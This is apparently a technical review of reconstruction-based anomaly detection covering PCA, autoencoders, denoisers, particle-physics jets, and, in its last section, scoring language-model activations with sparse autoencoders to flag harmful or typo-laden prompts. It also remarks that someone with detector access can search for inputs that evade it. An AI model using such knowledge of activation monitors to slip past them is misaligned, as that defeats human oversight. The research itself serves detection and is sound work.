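Scores are much higher if we bring back the 1,000 extra axes on which the familiar data are always 0. The denoiser perfectly removes the sensor noise on those axes, but the detector no longer has a clean input to compare with. The removed noise therefore adds about 10 to the score, as it did when the detector compared the output with y. A threshold set on clean data, where scores average 0.018, would flag every input, including familiar ones.

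Setting a new threshold on noisy familiar data stops the false alarms but does not restore the lost sensitivity. Sensor noise varies between inputs, which again hides the small difference in score between the novel point (0, 2) and the typical point (2, 0). The AUROC for telling them apart falls to about 0.6. The detector can't average this variation away with more draws of its own noise because every draw starts from the same noisy input, so only repeated measurements of the same object would help.

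Whether these alarms are false depends on what the user wants. A scan from a failing scanner does come from a different source, which a hospital might want to know, but a doctor looking for tumours would rather the detector ignored the difference. In *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Pinon, Trombetta and Lartizien (2025) treat such alarms as false. Their benchmark uses corrupted handwritten digits, and the detector has to distinguish the digits despite the corruption.

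To test robustness, researchers usually fit a detector on clean data and add noise only at evaluation. Brand, Slabbert and colleagues (2026) did this with simulated Large Hadron Collider collisions in *A quantum-inspired spiking variational autoencoder for robust anomaly detection at the LHC*. An autoencoder first compressed each collision to 32 numbers between −1 and 1. They then fitted each detector on ordinary collisions and tested it on three hypothetical signals of new physics, with noise of standard deviation up to 0.3.

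The detectors' accuracy depended on how the noise was spread across coordinates. With equal noise on every coordinate, the AUROC of the nearest-neighbour detector, the most accurate on clean data, fell from 0.891 to 0.501. When Brand and colleagues scaled the noise on each coordinate to the spread of the ordinary data there, keeping the total power the same, the detector kept 91% of its clean AUROC. Equal noise pushes inputs in directions where ordinary collisions hardly vary, like the 1,000 empty axes above, so even ordinary collisions end up far from their neighbours. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance kept only 58% of its clean AUROC even with the scaled noise, because that distance magnifies small changes in those directions.

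The paper's own detector is an autoencoder whose artificial neurons communicate in spikes. Its novelty score is the reconstruction error plus a mismatch in the code. On clean data it got 0.827, below the 0.877 of an otherwise identical network with ordinary spiking neurons, but under scaled noise it did better, with 0.79 against 0.69. A small disturbance also moved its novelty scores less, by 0.17 of their normal spread on average, against 0.60 to 0.70 for twelve comparison networks.

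Scores can also stay steady under noise because the detector gives nearly every input the same score. To check for this, Brand and colleagues removed the signal instead of adding noise. They blended each new-physics event with a randomly chosen ordinary one, in steps from 0% to 100% ordinary. If a detector tracks the signal, its AUROC should fall to chance (0.5) as the signal disappears, and theirs did, from 0.830. It dipped below 0.5 at about 75% ordinary, which makes sense because a blend of two events is usually less extreme than either one.

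The control is useful, but a detector that ignored its input completely would already have an AUROC of 0.5 on clean data. The more likely problem is a detector that responds to only some kinds of novelty. On one of the three signals, the new detector kept 97% of its clean AUROC under noise, but that AUROC was only 0.544, so it could hardly detect the signal even without noise.

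## How can an input far from the training data be reconstructed almost perfectly?

An autoencoder can usually reproduce some inputs that look nothing like the training data, so their reconstruction error is low. For a linear autoencoder, we can work out exactly which inputs it reproduces, and some of them lie as far from the training data as we like.

### A proof for principal component analysis

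PCA finds the d directions along which the training data vary most. Put these directions into the columns of a matrix V. They have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so VᵀV is the identity matrix. If the training data have mean zero, the code of an input x is Vᵀx, and the reconstruction is

x̂ = VVᵀx.

Now choose any d numbers, write them as a vector c, and let a = Vc. This is a point in the subspace that PCA keeps. Its reconstruction is

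â = VVᵀ(Vc) = V(VᵀV)c = Vc = a,

so its error is exactly zero. The vectors a and c have the same length, and c can be as long as we like. If the most distant training example is at distance R from the mean, a point a of length R + 1,000 is at least 1,000 away from every training example and still has zero error.

*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) revisits this result, which goes back to Bourlard and Kamp (1988). For the thin cloud from the earlier examples, PCA with one direction keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to 0, so the squared error of a familiar point averages 0.04. The novel points (20, 0) and (2000, 0) both have an error of 0, so a detector would rate them as more normal than practically every training example.

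Replacing squared error with cosine similarity or per-input explained variance doesn't help, because both equal 1 when the squared error is 0. On these two measures, a distant point close to the PCA subspace can even score better than a familiar one. PCA reconstructs the ordinary point (2, 0.2) as (2, 0) and the distant point (20, 0.2) as (20, 0), with a squared error of 0.04 for both. But the cosine similarity is 0.995 for the ordinary point and 0.99995 for the distant one, and the explained variance is 0.990 and 0.9999. The distant point scores higher because the same error is a smaller share of a longer vector.

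A linear autoencoder has the same weakness. When training reaches the lowest possible error, the encoder computes AVᵀx, where A is an invertible matrix that mixes the d principal directions, and the decoder multiplies the code by VA⁻¹. A and A⁻¹ cancel, leaving VVᵀx, as in PCA. Extra linear layers don't change this, because a chain of them equals a single matrix multiplication. If the data don't have mean zero, the constants that each layer adds centre them, and the perfectly reconstructed subspace passes through the training mean.

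### What nonlinear networks do

Most networks contain nonlinear units such as the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Bouman and Heskes give an example in which a network with a ReLU still reconstructs distant inputs perfectly. Every familiar input has two equal coordinates. Suppose the data run from (1, 1) to (3, 3). The code is a single ReLU unit that adds the two coordinates, and the decoder outputs half the code for each coordinate. The point (2, 2) gives a code of 4 and comes back as (2, 2). The point (1000, 1000) also comes back unchanged, because the unit is still active there. At (−1000, −1000) the sum is negative, so the unit outputs 0 and the point comes back as (0, 0), with a huge error.

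Larger ReLU networks can behave similarly. If we move away from the data in a straight line, each unit eventually stays on or stays off. From there, the output changes at a constant rate, so the error can stay low over a long distance. It usually becomes large eventually, because the output's rate of change rarely matches the input's exactly. If the output grows 1% too slowly, the squared error is about 1 at distance 100 and about 100 at distance 1,000.

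Bouman and Heskes trained autoencoders with a one-number code on synthetic two-dimensional datasets: one bell-shaped cluster, two such clusters, and a noisy parabola, with 100 points for each cluster or curve. They mapped the mean squared error across the plane and counted anything below 0.1 as near-perfect. With ReLU units and one cluster, they found a near-perfect region well outside the data, where errors were lower than in much of the cluster. On the parabola, regions of low error extended outwards in straight lines, even when the network had hidden layers of 100 and 20 units.

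Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, did better. With one cluster, the low-error region ended about where the data did. With two clusters, points in a band between them had lower errors than many familiar points.

Bouman and Heskes trained an image autoencoder with a two-number code on the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. They found an artificial image that doesn't clearly resemble any of the three but has an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. These errors are presumably summed over all pixels, because the pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and a mean squared error couldn't exceed 1. In a network trained on 0s and 1s, a blend of the two digits had an error of 0.022, while the lowest error on a training image was 1.61. Anyone with access to a detector can search for inputs like these, so a detector that works on accidental novelty may still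 fail against someone trying to evade it.

The gaps are so large partly because a two-number code reconstructs real handwriting fairly poorly. Yamaç and colleagues repeated the experiment with real novel digits, which are a fairer test. With 4, 5 and 7 as the familiar digits and the other seven as novel, they got an AUROC of 0.866, which rose to 0.893 with a nine-number code. The network still reconstructed the digit 1 with a small error, although its training data contained no 1s.

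These failures are hard to predict. Bouman and Heskes report that the failures depended on which digits were familiar and on the random starting weights, and that a low-error region could vanish after one pass through the training data and reappear after the next. Not every low-error region is a mistake. One, at the edge of the 1s, contained 1s with an unusual slant, which a user would probably want the detector to accept.

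### Between clusters and in new combinations

A decoder is a continuous function, and its codes usually form one connected region, so its outputs are connected too. If the familiar data form two separate clusters, a network that reproduces both must also be able to produce outputs between them. *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (Yoon, Noh and Park, 2021) shows this with two clusters in the plane and a one-number code. Points midway between the clusters had lower reconstruction errors than some training points.

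If a linear model reproduces the vectors u and v, it also reproduces every weighted sum of them. Suppose every familiar input lies on either the horizontal or the vertical axis. A linear model that reproduces both axes must reproduce the whole plane, including the point (5, 5), which is on neither. Yamaç and colleagues conclude that only a nonlinear model can reproduce several such pieces without also reproducing everything they span. They treat interpolation between clusters and extrapolation beyond them as the same failure, in which the model's range of possible outputs is too large.

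An autoencoder can also reconstruct new combinations of familiar parts. Yoon and colleagues trained one on all ten digits and tested how well its reconstruction error detected altered digits. The AUROC was 0.523, close to chance, for digits with the top or bottom half blanked out, and 0.761 for images that joined the top half of one digit to the bottom half of a different one. They explain that the network reconstructs each part of an image separately, whether or not the parts belong together.

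A digit that was missing from training can be hard to detect from its reconstruction error. Yoon and colleagues trained on nine digits and treated the tenth as novel. The AUROC was 0.843 for 2 but only 0.542 for 7 and 0.537 for 9. An overlaid 4 and 7 look rather like a 9, so the network probably had all the strokes it needed. For 1, the AUROC was 0.131, probably in part because simple images are easy to reconstruct.

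### Copying the input

In all these cases, the network reconstructs some novel inputs but not others. A network with enough capacity can fail more completely by learning to copy any input. Yoon and colleagues found that an autoencoder with a three-number code nearly did this on two-dimensional data.

*A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection* shows copying develop during training. Three kinds of network learned to reconstruct features of the photographs in MVTec AD, with one network for all 15 kinds of object. Training error kept falling, but the AUROC for detecting anomalies peaked and then dropped sharply. The paper calls this copying the "identical shortcut". When the researchers trained a separate network of the simplest kind for each object, the AUROC kept rising as the error fell.

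The paper explains this with a single layer that computes y = Wx + b. Setting W to the identity matrix and b to 0 gives zero error on both the training features and the anomalous ones. But training only requires W to preserve the directions in which the training features vary. Features from fifteen kinds of object probably vary in more directions than features from one, which would push W closer to the identity and could explain why the shared network did worse.

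Restricting a network helps it detect unfamiliar inputs when it would otherwise copy them. *Quasi-Binarized Autoencoders* (2026) tests two restrictions on medical images: a bottleneck that limits how many bits reach the decoder, and training on deliberately corrupted images. With neither, the network copied its input and the mean AUROC was 0.590. The bottleneck alone raised it to 0.805, corruption alone to 0.797, and both to 0.828.

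### Does a small enough code solve the problem?

In *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024) argue that a small code rules out copying, so detectors don't need more complicated safeguards against it. They consider a linear bottleneck that turns D numbers into a code of d numbers and back into D. To copy every input, the product of its two weight matrices must equal the identity. That imposes D² equations on 2Dd weights, and they conclude that copying is impossible if d is less than D/2.

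An autoencoder whose code has fewer dimensions (d) than its input (D) can't copy every input, because its outputs fill at most d dimensions. But it can still reproduce every point in those d dimensions, however far from the training data, as PCA does. Bouman and Heskes used a two-number code, far below the limit for copying, and still found unfamiliar images that the network reconstructed with almost no error. Cai and colleagues also accept that a network with a small code reconstructs some abnormal regions.

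The best code size also varies a lot between data sets. The table shows the AUROC from reconstruction error for several sizes. The MNIST results come from Denouden and colleagues, who treated one digit as familiar, and from Yoon and colleagues, who treated the digit 9 as novel and the rest as familiar. The medical results come from Cai and colleagues.

| Numbers in the code | Familiar digit 0 | Familiar digit 2 | Novel digit 9 | Chest X-rays | Brain MRI |
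|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.948 | 0.872 | 0.626 | 0.675 | 0.473 |
| 4 | 0.983 | 0.900 | 0.748 | 0.729 | 0.708 |
| 8 | 0.989 | 0.810 | 0.825 | 0.694 | 0.841 |
| 16 | 0.979 | 0.827 | 0.614 | 0.675 | 0.859 |
| 32 | 0.957 | 0.738 | 0.525 | 0.628 | 0.871 |
| 128 | 0.854 | 0.715 | 0.546 | 0.605 | 0.865 |

A four-number code is best for the chest X-rays but lowers the AUROC on brain MRI by 0.16 compared with a 32-number code. Cai and colleagues suggest that MRI scans of healthy people contain more information and so need a larger code. They chose the best sizes using the test results, a practice they call undesirable because it requires labelled anomalies.

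Choosing the model with the lowest error on familiar inputs can mean choosing a worse anomaly detector. *Mitigating the reconstruction-detection trade-off in VAE-based unsupervised anomaly detection* (2026) compares 12 autoencoders that differ in code size and in how strongly a penalty restricts the code. The less restricted models reconstructed healthy images better but detected anomalies worse. In *Anomaly detection with spiking neural networks for LHC physics* (2025), longer codes lowered an ordinary autoencoder's training error but generally made it a worse detector.

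Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Do autoencoders need a bottleneck for anomaly detection?*, take the opposite view. They removed the bottleneck by making the code at least as long as the input and by adding skip connections, which pass information from the encoder's layers straight to the decoder's. Together, these changes raised the AUROC of an ordinary autoencoder from 0.686 to 0.820 when CIFAR photographs were the familiar images and house numbers were the novel ones, but lowered it from 0.986 to 0.858 when clothing was familiar and handwritten digits were novel.

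So a network without a bottleneck doesn't always learn to copy. But Yong and Brintrup trained their image networks for only 20 passes through the data, and copying can take longer to develop. Their results on house numbers are also hard to compare with others. Ordinary autoencoders with a bottleneck scored only 0.175 on this task in the study by Yoon and colleagues and even lower in the one by Graham and colleagues, so other parts of the set-up must matter at least as much as the bottleneck.

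Code length can also be a misleading measure of how restricted a network is. Denouden and colleagues used a code of 798 numbers, more than the 784 pixels in the image, and still got an AUROC of 0.905 with 0 as the familiar digit. But by their description, earlier layers had already reduced each image to about 98 numbers, so the network had a bottleneck.

### Anomalies in the training data

Training data often contain a few unnoticed anomalies, and training rewards the network for reconstructing those too. Hawkins and colleagues expected the network to reconstruct such rare examples poorly anyway. Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders*, found that this may hold only early in training. They trained an autoencoder with a 32-number code on a set of digits that was 95% 0s and 5% 2s. At first, the error on the 0s fell much faster.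 After more than 4,000 passes through the data, the network reconstructed both digits about equally well.

They explain that large errors produce large corrections to the weights. Once the network reconstructs the 0s well, the 0s contribute little to each update, so the few 2s start to dominate. Stopping training early preserves the gap in reconstruction error between the two digits, but the network hasn't yet learned to reconstruct the 0s accurately. Using a smaller network has a similar drawback.

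It is less clear how much of the detector's poor accuracy came from the contamination. With 1% of 2s in the training data, the autoencoder's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on normal images and on anomalies) was 0.69. With 0.1%, or about six images, it was 0.68. It was also 0.69 and 0.68 on digits that had never appeared in training. If the detector failed mainly because the network had learned to reconstruct the 2s, accuracy should have been higher on the other digits and with fewer 2s. More likely, the network could reconstruct most digits whether or not it had trained on them.

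Results on numerical tables give clearer evidence that anomalies in the training data harm detection. In *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026), one reconstruction-based detector's mean AUROC on seven small data sets fell from 0.833 with clean training data to 0.751 with 5% anomalies, 0.735 with 10% and 0.720 with 20%. Most of the drop occurred with the first 5% of anomalies.

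Denoisers have the same problem, because a denoiser trained on an anomaly learns to turn noisy copies of it back into the anomaly. *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) found that anomalies in the training data hurt every detector in its benchmark that used reconstruction or the slope of the log density.

One response is to remove the anomalies before they do much harm. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) finds them by tracking the cosine similarity between each training example and its reconstruction early in training, without needing to know how many there are. Beggel and colleagues also remove suspected anomalies during training. With 1% of 2s, their method raised the balanced accuracy from 0.69 to 0.94. Most of that gain came from switching to an adversarial autoencoder, which gave 0.91 on its own. This type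 of autoencoder forces the codes to follow a chosen distribution and also uses the code in its novelty score.

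## Why can an unfamiliar input look more normal than the training data?

Some unfamiliar inputs are easier to reconstruct than the training data, so a reconstruction score ranks them as more normal. When Javid and colleagues scored images by a denoiser's squared error alone, this inversion was severe. The AUROC for house numbers was 0.148 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and 0.122 with CIFAR-100, which means the house numbers looked more normal than the familiar images in over 85% of comparisons. The plain autoencoder did even worse on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.032. Such failures can come from networks that reproduce more than they should, as the previous section described, but inversion can happen even with an ideal denoiser.

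### Splitting the gap into two parts

Javid and colleagues proved this by splitting the difference between the average novel score and the average familiar score into two parts.

Let p be the distribution of the familiar data and q that of the novel data, with ideal denoisers D_p and D_q. The detector uses only D_p, and D_q appears only in the proof. Let H_p be the average squared error of D_p on familiar data, and H_q that of D_q on novel data. These errors measure how hard each kind of data is to denoise, even with its ideal denoiser.

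The average familiar score is H_p. For a novel input x with noisy copy y, we can write the detector's residual as

x − D_p(y) = [x − D_q(y)] + [D_q(y) − D_p(y)].

Now fix y and average over all the novel inputs that could have produced it. The first bracket averages to zero, because D_q(y) is the mean of those inputs. The second bracket doesn't change, because it depends only on y. When we square the sum, the cross term therefore vanishes, and the average novel score is H_q plus the average of |D_q(y) − D_p(y)|². Subtracting the familiar score gives

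gap = (H_q − H_p) + average of |D_q(y) − D_p(y)|².

By Tweedie's formula, the outputs of the two denoisers differ by σ² times the difference between the slopes of the two log densities. The second term is therefore σ⁴ times the average squared difference between the slopes, taken over noisy novel inputs. It measures how badly the familiar model fits the novel data, and it is never negative. The first term is negative if the novel data are easier to denoise than the familiar data. The score inverts exactly when the first term is negative and larger in magnitude than the second.

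Suppose the inputs are single numbers with mean 0 and a variance of 4 in the familiar data and 1 in the novel data. With σ = 1, D_p multiplies its input by 0.8 and D_q by 0.5. The difficulties are H_p = 0.8 and H_q = 0.5, a difference of −0.3. The multipliers also differ by 0.3, and the noisy novel inputs have a variance of 2, so the mismatch is 0.3² × 2 = 0.18. Adding this to −0.3 gives a gap of −0.12, so the novel inputs score 0.68 on average, against 0.8 for the familiar ones.

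A larger network or more training data would not fix this, since D_p is already the best possible denoiser for the familiar data.

The formula also implies that, with ideal denoisers, inversion can't happen in both directions at the same noise level. If we swap the roles of the two data sets, the difficulty term changes sign and the mismatch term stays non-negative, so the two gaps add up to at least zero and can't both be negative. The image results fit this. With house numbers as the familiar data, squared error alone had an AUROC of 0.993 on CIFAR-10 and 0.994 on CIFAR-100.

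### Novel data that vary less

For Gaussian data with mean zero, the score can be inverted at every noise level. In the two-axis example, the part of the score that depends on the input was [σ²/(v + σ²)]² x² on each axis, where v is the familiar variance. Averaged over a novel data set with variance w on that axis, x² becomes w. The leftover noise is the same for both data sets and cancels, so

gap = Σ [σ²/(v + σ²)]² (w − v).

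If the novel data vary less than the familiar data on some axis and no more on any other, the gap is negative at every σ. For example, if a faulty sensor halves all its readings, the long thin cloud shrinks to standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The average score of these readings is 0.0168 at σ² = 0.01, compared with 0.0180 for familiar points. At σ² = 1 it is 0.69 compared with 0.84, and at σ² = 100 it is 1.08 compared with 3.89. If the novel data vary less on one axis and more on another, the sign of the gap can change with σ.

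Inversion gets worse as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose the familiar data vary equally along every axis, the novel data have half the spread, and the detector averages over enough noise draws to remove the variation they cause. The AUROC is about 0.30 with one axis and practically 0 with 100, because each input's score then sums over many axes and stays close to its group's average.

Rotating the cloud doesn't change how hard it is to denoise, so the difficulty term is zero and only the mismatch remains. Rotated data therefore never score lower on average than familiar data.

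### Novel data between two groups

Javid and colleagues also analyse familiar data that lie on two parallel sheets, with novel data on the plane midway between them. Variation along the sheets is the same for both and cancels, which leaves only the direction across the sheets. The earlier example of 0s and 10s has the same structure, with a novel value of 5 in the middle. These are the expected squared errors under the ideal denoiser:

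| Noise level σ | Novel value 5 | Familiar values 0 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.1 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 11.2 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 19.9 |
| 30 | 0.7 | 24.3 |

With little noise, the denoiser returns the 0s and 10s almost unchanged. Noise pushes the novel 5 slightly to one side, and the denoiser usually moves it most of the way to 0 or 10. With strong noise, inputs from the two groups overlap, so the denoiser returns something close to the average, 5. The error is then close to zero for the novel value and about 5 for every familiar one. As the noise increases, the novel value's error falls below the familiar values' error when σ is a little below 5, about half the distance between the groups.

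Here, unlike with the faulty sensor, lowering the noise level restores the right order. By the general theorem, for any two sheets, the score ranks inputs in the wrong order when the noise is large enough compared with the distance between the sheets, and in the right order when the noise is small enough.

With more clusters, the outcome also depends on their shape. One 16-dimensional simulation had four clusters of familiar data and a single round cluster of novel data at the centre. As the familiar clusters stretched out along more directions, the AUROC of the ideal denoiser's error fell from about 0.61 to 0.30. At 0.30, a novel input usually has a lower error than a familiar one. Moving the familiar clusters further apart usually gave novel inputs the higher error again. With only two familiar clusters, this reversal did not occur at the same noise level in any tested setting.

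### Measuring the two parts on house numbers

To test whether easy denoising explains the real failures, Javid and colleagues estimated both parts of the gap for the two most strongly inverted pairs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against SVHN's house numbers. They replaced the ideal denoisers with trained networks, including one trained on house numbers. They estimated the mismatch term by comparing the two networks' outputs on the same noisy house numbers.

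The house numbers were easier to denoise for a model trained on them than the CIFAR photographs were for a model trained on CIFAR, so the difficulty term was negative. The mismatch term offset only 18% to 51% of it, depending on the noise level and the pair, so the house numbers still looked more normal than the photographs.

The decomposition is exact only for ideal denoisers, so the two estimated parts need not add up to the observed gap. Their sum was within 1.3% of the gap for σ up to 0.34 and within 8.3% at all levels tested, which is good evidence that the explanation is right for these two pairs. The study did not measure the parts for milder failures, such as telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, where squared error alone was only slightly better than chance.

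### Why LPIPS can still separate them

Graham and colleagues' detector separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. Its 100 noise levels can't explain this result, because squared error alone did worse than chance using all 100.

Inversion also occurs with the full reverse process. In the example of 0s and 10s, an ideal reverse process always turns a noisy 5 into 0 or 10, so the squared error for 5 is 25 at every noise level. The full process doubles the error for the familiar 0s and 10s, to about 40 at σ = 10.

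The remaining factor is the distance measure. The decomposition holds only for squared error, because the cross term vanishes only when the residual is squared and summed over coordinates. Neither paper tests why LPIPS avoids the problem, but its design suggests a reason. A smooth image has little detail for the denoiser to get wrong, so the squared error is small even if the denoiser changes the few details in the image. LPIPS rescales its feature vectors to length 1, so a change to a faint pattern can count as much as a change to a strong one. Its pretrained features are probably also more sensitive to changes in a digit's shape than a sum over pixels is.

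In *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), an autoencoder trained with squared error on CIFAR-10 blurred familiar and novel images alike. Squared error was generally a weaker novelty score than LPIPS, which could detect novel images well even with this model. Using LPIPS for training as well as scoring improved the results further.

LPIPS does not guarantee reliable detection, though. It could not separate faces from CIFAR-10 photographs, and Graham's combined score tended to rate house numbers as more normal than ImageNet-64 images when ImageNet-64 was the familiar data.

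### A one-way pattern in particle physics

Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider look for new particles by searching for unusual *jets*, the narrow sprays of particles that collisions produce. Most jets come from light quarks or gluons and are called QCD jets, after quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force. A fast-moving top quark decays into three parts, so its jet usually has three prongs and a more complicated shape than a QCD jet.

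Finke, Krämer and colleagues (2021), in *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics*, turned simulated jets into 40-by-40-pixel images and trained an autoencoder with a 32-number code on 100,000 of them. The autoencoder detected top jets with an AUROC of 0.912 after training on QCD jets, but the same design trained on top jets detected QCD jets with an AUROC of 0.365, which is worse than guessing.

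The autoencoder reconstructed jets rather poorly, even in the first result, which looks like a success. The brightest pixels dominate squared error, and in a typical top jet the network reproduced about four of them well and ignored most of the rest. Jets with fewer non-zero pixels had lower errors, and QCD jets tend to have fewer. Even among jets with the same number of non-zero pixels, the network trained on top jets reconstructed QCD jets better than top jets. Training on top jets made it better at reconstructing top jets and worse at reconstructing QCD jets, but not by enough to reverse the order.

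Finke and colleagues call this a *complexity bias*. They tried to reduce it by brightening the dim pixels before training:

| Pixel values | Trained on QCD jets, top jets novel | Trained on top jets, QCD jets novel |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.912 | 0.365 |
| Square root | 0.919 | 0.566 |
| Fourth root | 0.744 | 0.686 |
| All non-zero pixels equal | 0.404 | 0.704 |

The fourth root gives a detector that works in both directions, though neither result is very good. Most of the gain in the second column comes from a bias in the opposite direction, because brightening made jets with few pixels harder to reconstruct. None of the detectors trained on top jets beat a rule that counts non-zero pixels. In the last row, the inversion is in the other column.

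The pattern is not specific to top quarks. *NAE, Statistically* (Das, Ostertag-Henning and colleagues, 2026) reports that squared error finds a complex signal in a simpler background but not a simple signal in a more complex one. It finds QCD jets among *semi-visible jets*, a hypothetical kind in which some of the particles escape detection, but not semi-visible jets among QCD jets. This is a serious limitation for a search meant to find any kind of new physics, which needn't look more complicated than known physics.

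The decomposition above is for denoisers and doesn't strictly apply to an autoencoder with a short code, but the result is similar because the simpler data lose less in the bottleneck.

*A Normalized Autoencoder for LHC Triggers* (2022) argues that the physics should allow detection in both directions, since each kind of jet occupies large regions that the other rarely enters. It calls a method *symmetric* if it works in both directions without changes to the network or its training. Finke and colleagues recommend at least swapping the familiar and novel data in any test, because a high AUROC in one direction may come mostly from the bias.

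### Small activations

An unfamiliar input can also look more normal because the vector given to the autoencoder has a smaller magnitude. Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied autoencoders that reconstruct the activations just before a classifier's final layer. Classifiers tend to produce smaller activations for images unlike their training data, and smaller vectors tend to have smaller reconstruction errors.

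The argument uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear within each region of its input space. For an input x in a given region, the output is Γx + B, where the matrix Γ and the vector B are fixed for that region. The length of the residual then satisfies

|x − x̂| ≤ ‖I − Γ‖ |x| + |B|,

where I is the identity matrix and ‖I − Γ‖ is the most that I − Γ can stretch a vector. The limit on the error therefore grows with the length of the input. In the extreme case, an image of all zeros passes through a network without offset constants and comes back as all zeros, a perfect reconstruction of an image that may look nothing like the training data.

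An upper limit doesn't show that longer inputs actually get larger errors, and Γ and B change from region to region. The experiments are more convincing. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and the length of the residual as the score, switching from pixels to activations lowered the AUROC from 0.892 to 0.367 on cropped TinyImageNet photographs and from 0.700 to 0.075 on cropped photographs of scenes. Zhou then divided the length of the residual by the length of the input, which raised the AUROCs on activations to 0.986 and 0.981. On three other novel sets, the AUROC of the undivided score stayed above 0.5, at 0.801 to 0.823, and dividing raised it to about 0.95.

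Suppose a familiar activation has length 10 and a residual of length 2, while a novel one has length 4 and a residual of length 1.6. The novel activation looks more normal because its squared error is lower, 2.56 against 4. But its residual is twice as large relative to its length, 0.4 against 0.2.

Dividing by length corrects only this kind of inversion. If novel inputs have the same length as familiar ones but are simpler, every error is divided by about the same number, so the order stays the same. The division also discards the length, which was a sign of novelty in these experiments.

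### Would flagging unusually low scores help?

If unfamiliar inputs can score lower than familiar ones, a detector could flag scores that are unusually high or low. Suppose familiar scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and novel scores have the same spread but a mean of −2. Ranking inputs by the score itself gives an AUROC of about 0.08, while ranking them by the score's distance from the familiar mean gives about 0.85.

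The two-sided score does worse when novel inputs score high, as they should. If their mean is +2, the ordinary score has an AUROC of 0.92 and the two-sided one again has 0.85. At a false positive rate of 5%, the ordinary detector catches about 64% of these inputs and the two-sided one about 52%. That loss might be acceptable if we don't know whether novel inputs will score high or low.

A two-sided score can also be inverted, rating novel inputs as more typical than familiar ones. If the novel scores have the same mean as the familiar ones but half the spread, the ordinary AUROC is 0.5 and the two-sided AUROC is about 0.30, because the novel scores tend to lie closer to the mean.

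Graham and colleagues tested the idea, though on densities from a Glow model rather than reconstruction errors. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, flagging low densities gave an AUROC of 0.061 on house numbers and 0.523 on faces. Scoring inputs by how far their density was from the training average, in either direction, raised the AUROC on house numbers to 0.886 but lowered it on faces to 0.403. Across their 15 dataset pairs, the two-sided score helped a lot on the three most strongly inverted pairs and did little for the rest.

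For a denoiser, it is probably better to apply the two-sided test at each noise level before combining the levels. In the example of 0s and 10s, the novel value 5 scores far above the training data at σ = 1 and far below it at σ = 30, so averaging the standardised scores first could cancel the two deviations. Even when applied at each level, the test can't separate novel inputs from familiar ones if their scores overlap at every level.

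## Do these scores work on the internal activations of language models?

Reconstruction scores almost perfectly detect large changes in a language model's activations, such as those caused by typos in most of the words, but they do less well on subtle changes. Detectors that learn only from safe prompts reach AUROCs of about 0.8 to 0.92 at detecting harmful prompts. One reconstruction detector does much better, but it also uses labelled unsafe examples.

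### Why score activations instead of text?

A language model splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words or single characters) and computes a vector for each one. Each layer adds to this vector, and its value after a chosen layer is the activation that a detector scores. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, each token's activation has 4,096 numbers.

Text is awkward to score by reconstruction because there is no natural squared error between two sentences. Activations are vectors of fixed length, so squared error and cosine similarity apply directly. Activations also depend on what the model computes from the text, and a detector can score them before the model starts its answer.

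Deciding what "familiar" should mean is harder. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) points out that training on web-scale text has made the distinction between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs less clear. Researchers therefore usually pick a narrower familiar set, such as safe prompts or stories without typos, and fit the detector to the model's activations on that set. An input unlike that set then counts as novel, even if the language model's training data contained many like it.

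### What a sparse autoencoder does with an unfamiliar activation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns an activation x into a code z = ReLU(Wx + b) and reconstructs it as x̂ = Dz. Each column of D is a direction, usually called a *feature*, and the code gives the strength of each feature. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ zᵢ,

where the penalty λ pushes most entries of the code to zero.

The sparsity penalty applies only during training, so nothing limits the number of active features on a new input. An unfamiliar activation can therefore have a large error, an unusually large number of active features, or both. Some SAEs instead keep exactly the k strongest features, so the number of active features is fixed.

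The error also grows with the number of active features. Suppose the features are perpendicular and an activation contains one of them with strength a. The SAE's loss is lowest when the strength it assigns, z, minimises (a − z)² + λz, which gives z = a − λ/2 (or 0 if that is negative). With λ = 2, the SAE reconstructs every active feature with a strength that is too low by 1. An activation with 20 active features then has a squared error of 20, and one with 30 has a squared error of 30, even though the SAE has the right features for both. A higher error may therefore only reflect more active features.

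### Typos and the energy score

In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) built a setting where it is clear which inputs are unfamiliar. They trained a small language model with 25 million parameters on TinyStories, simple stories that GPT-4 generated and that should contain almost no typos. The model processes text one character at a time, so a typo doesn't change how a word splits into tokens. They then trained an SAE on the activations of each of the model's eight layers, using the same stories.

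The unfamiliar text had one typo in each of a chosen share of its words, made by swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one from a nearby key, or changing the capitalisation. The number of different features active over a text grew almost in proportion to the number of typos. At layer 6, the count was nearly 30% higher with a typo in every word than on clean text.

Their novelty score, the *energy score*, combines the error with the features:

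F(x) = |x − x̂|²/s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

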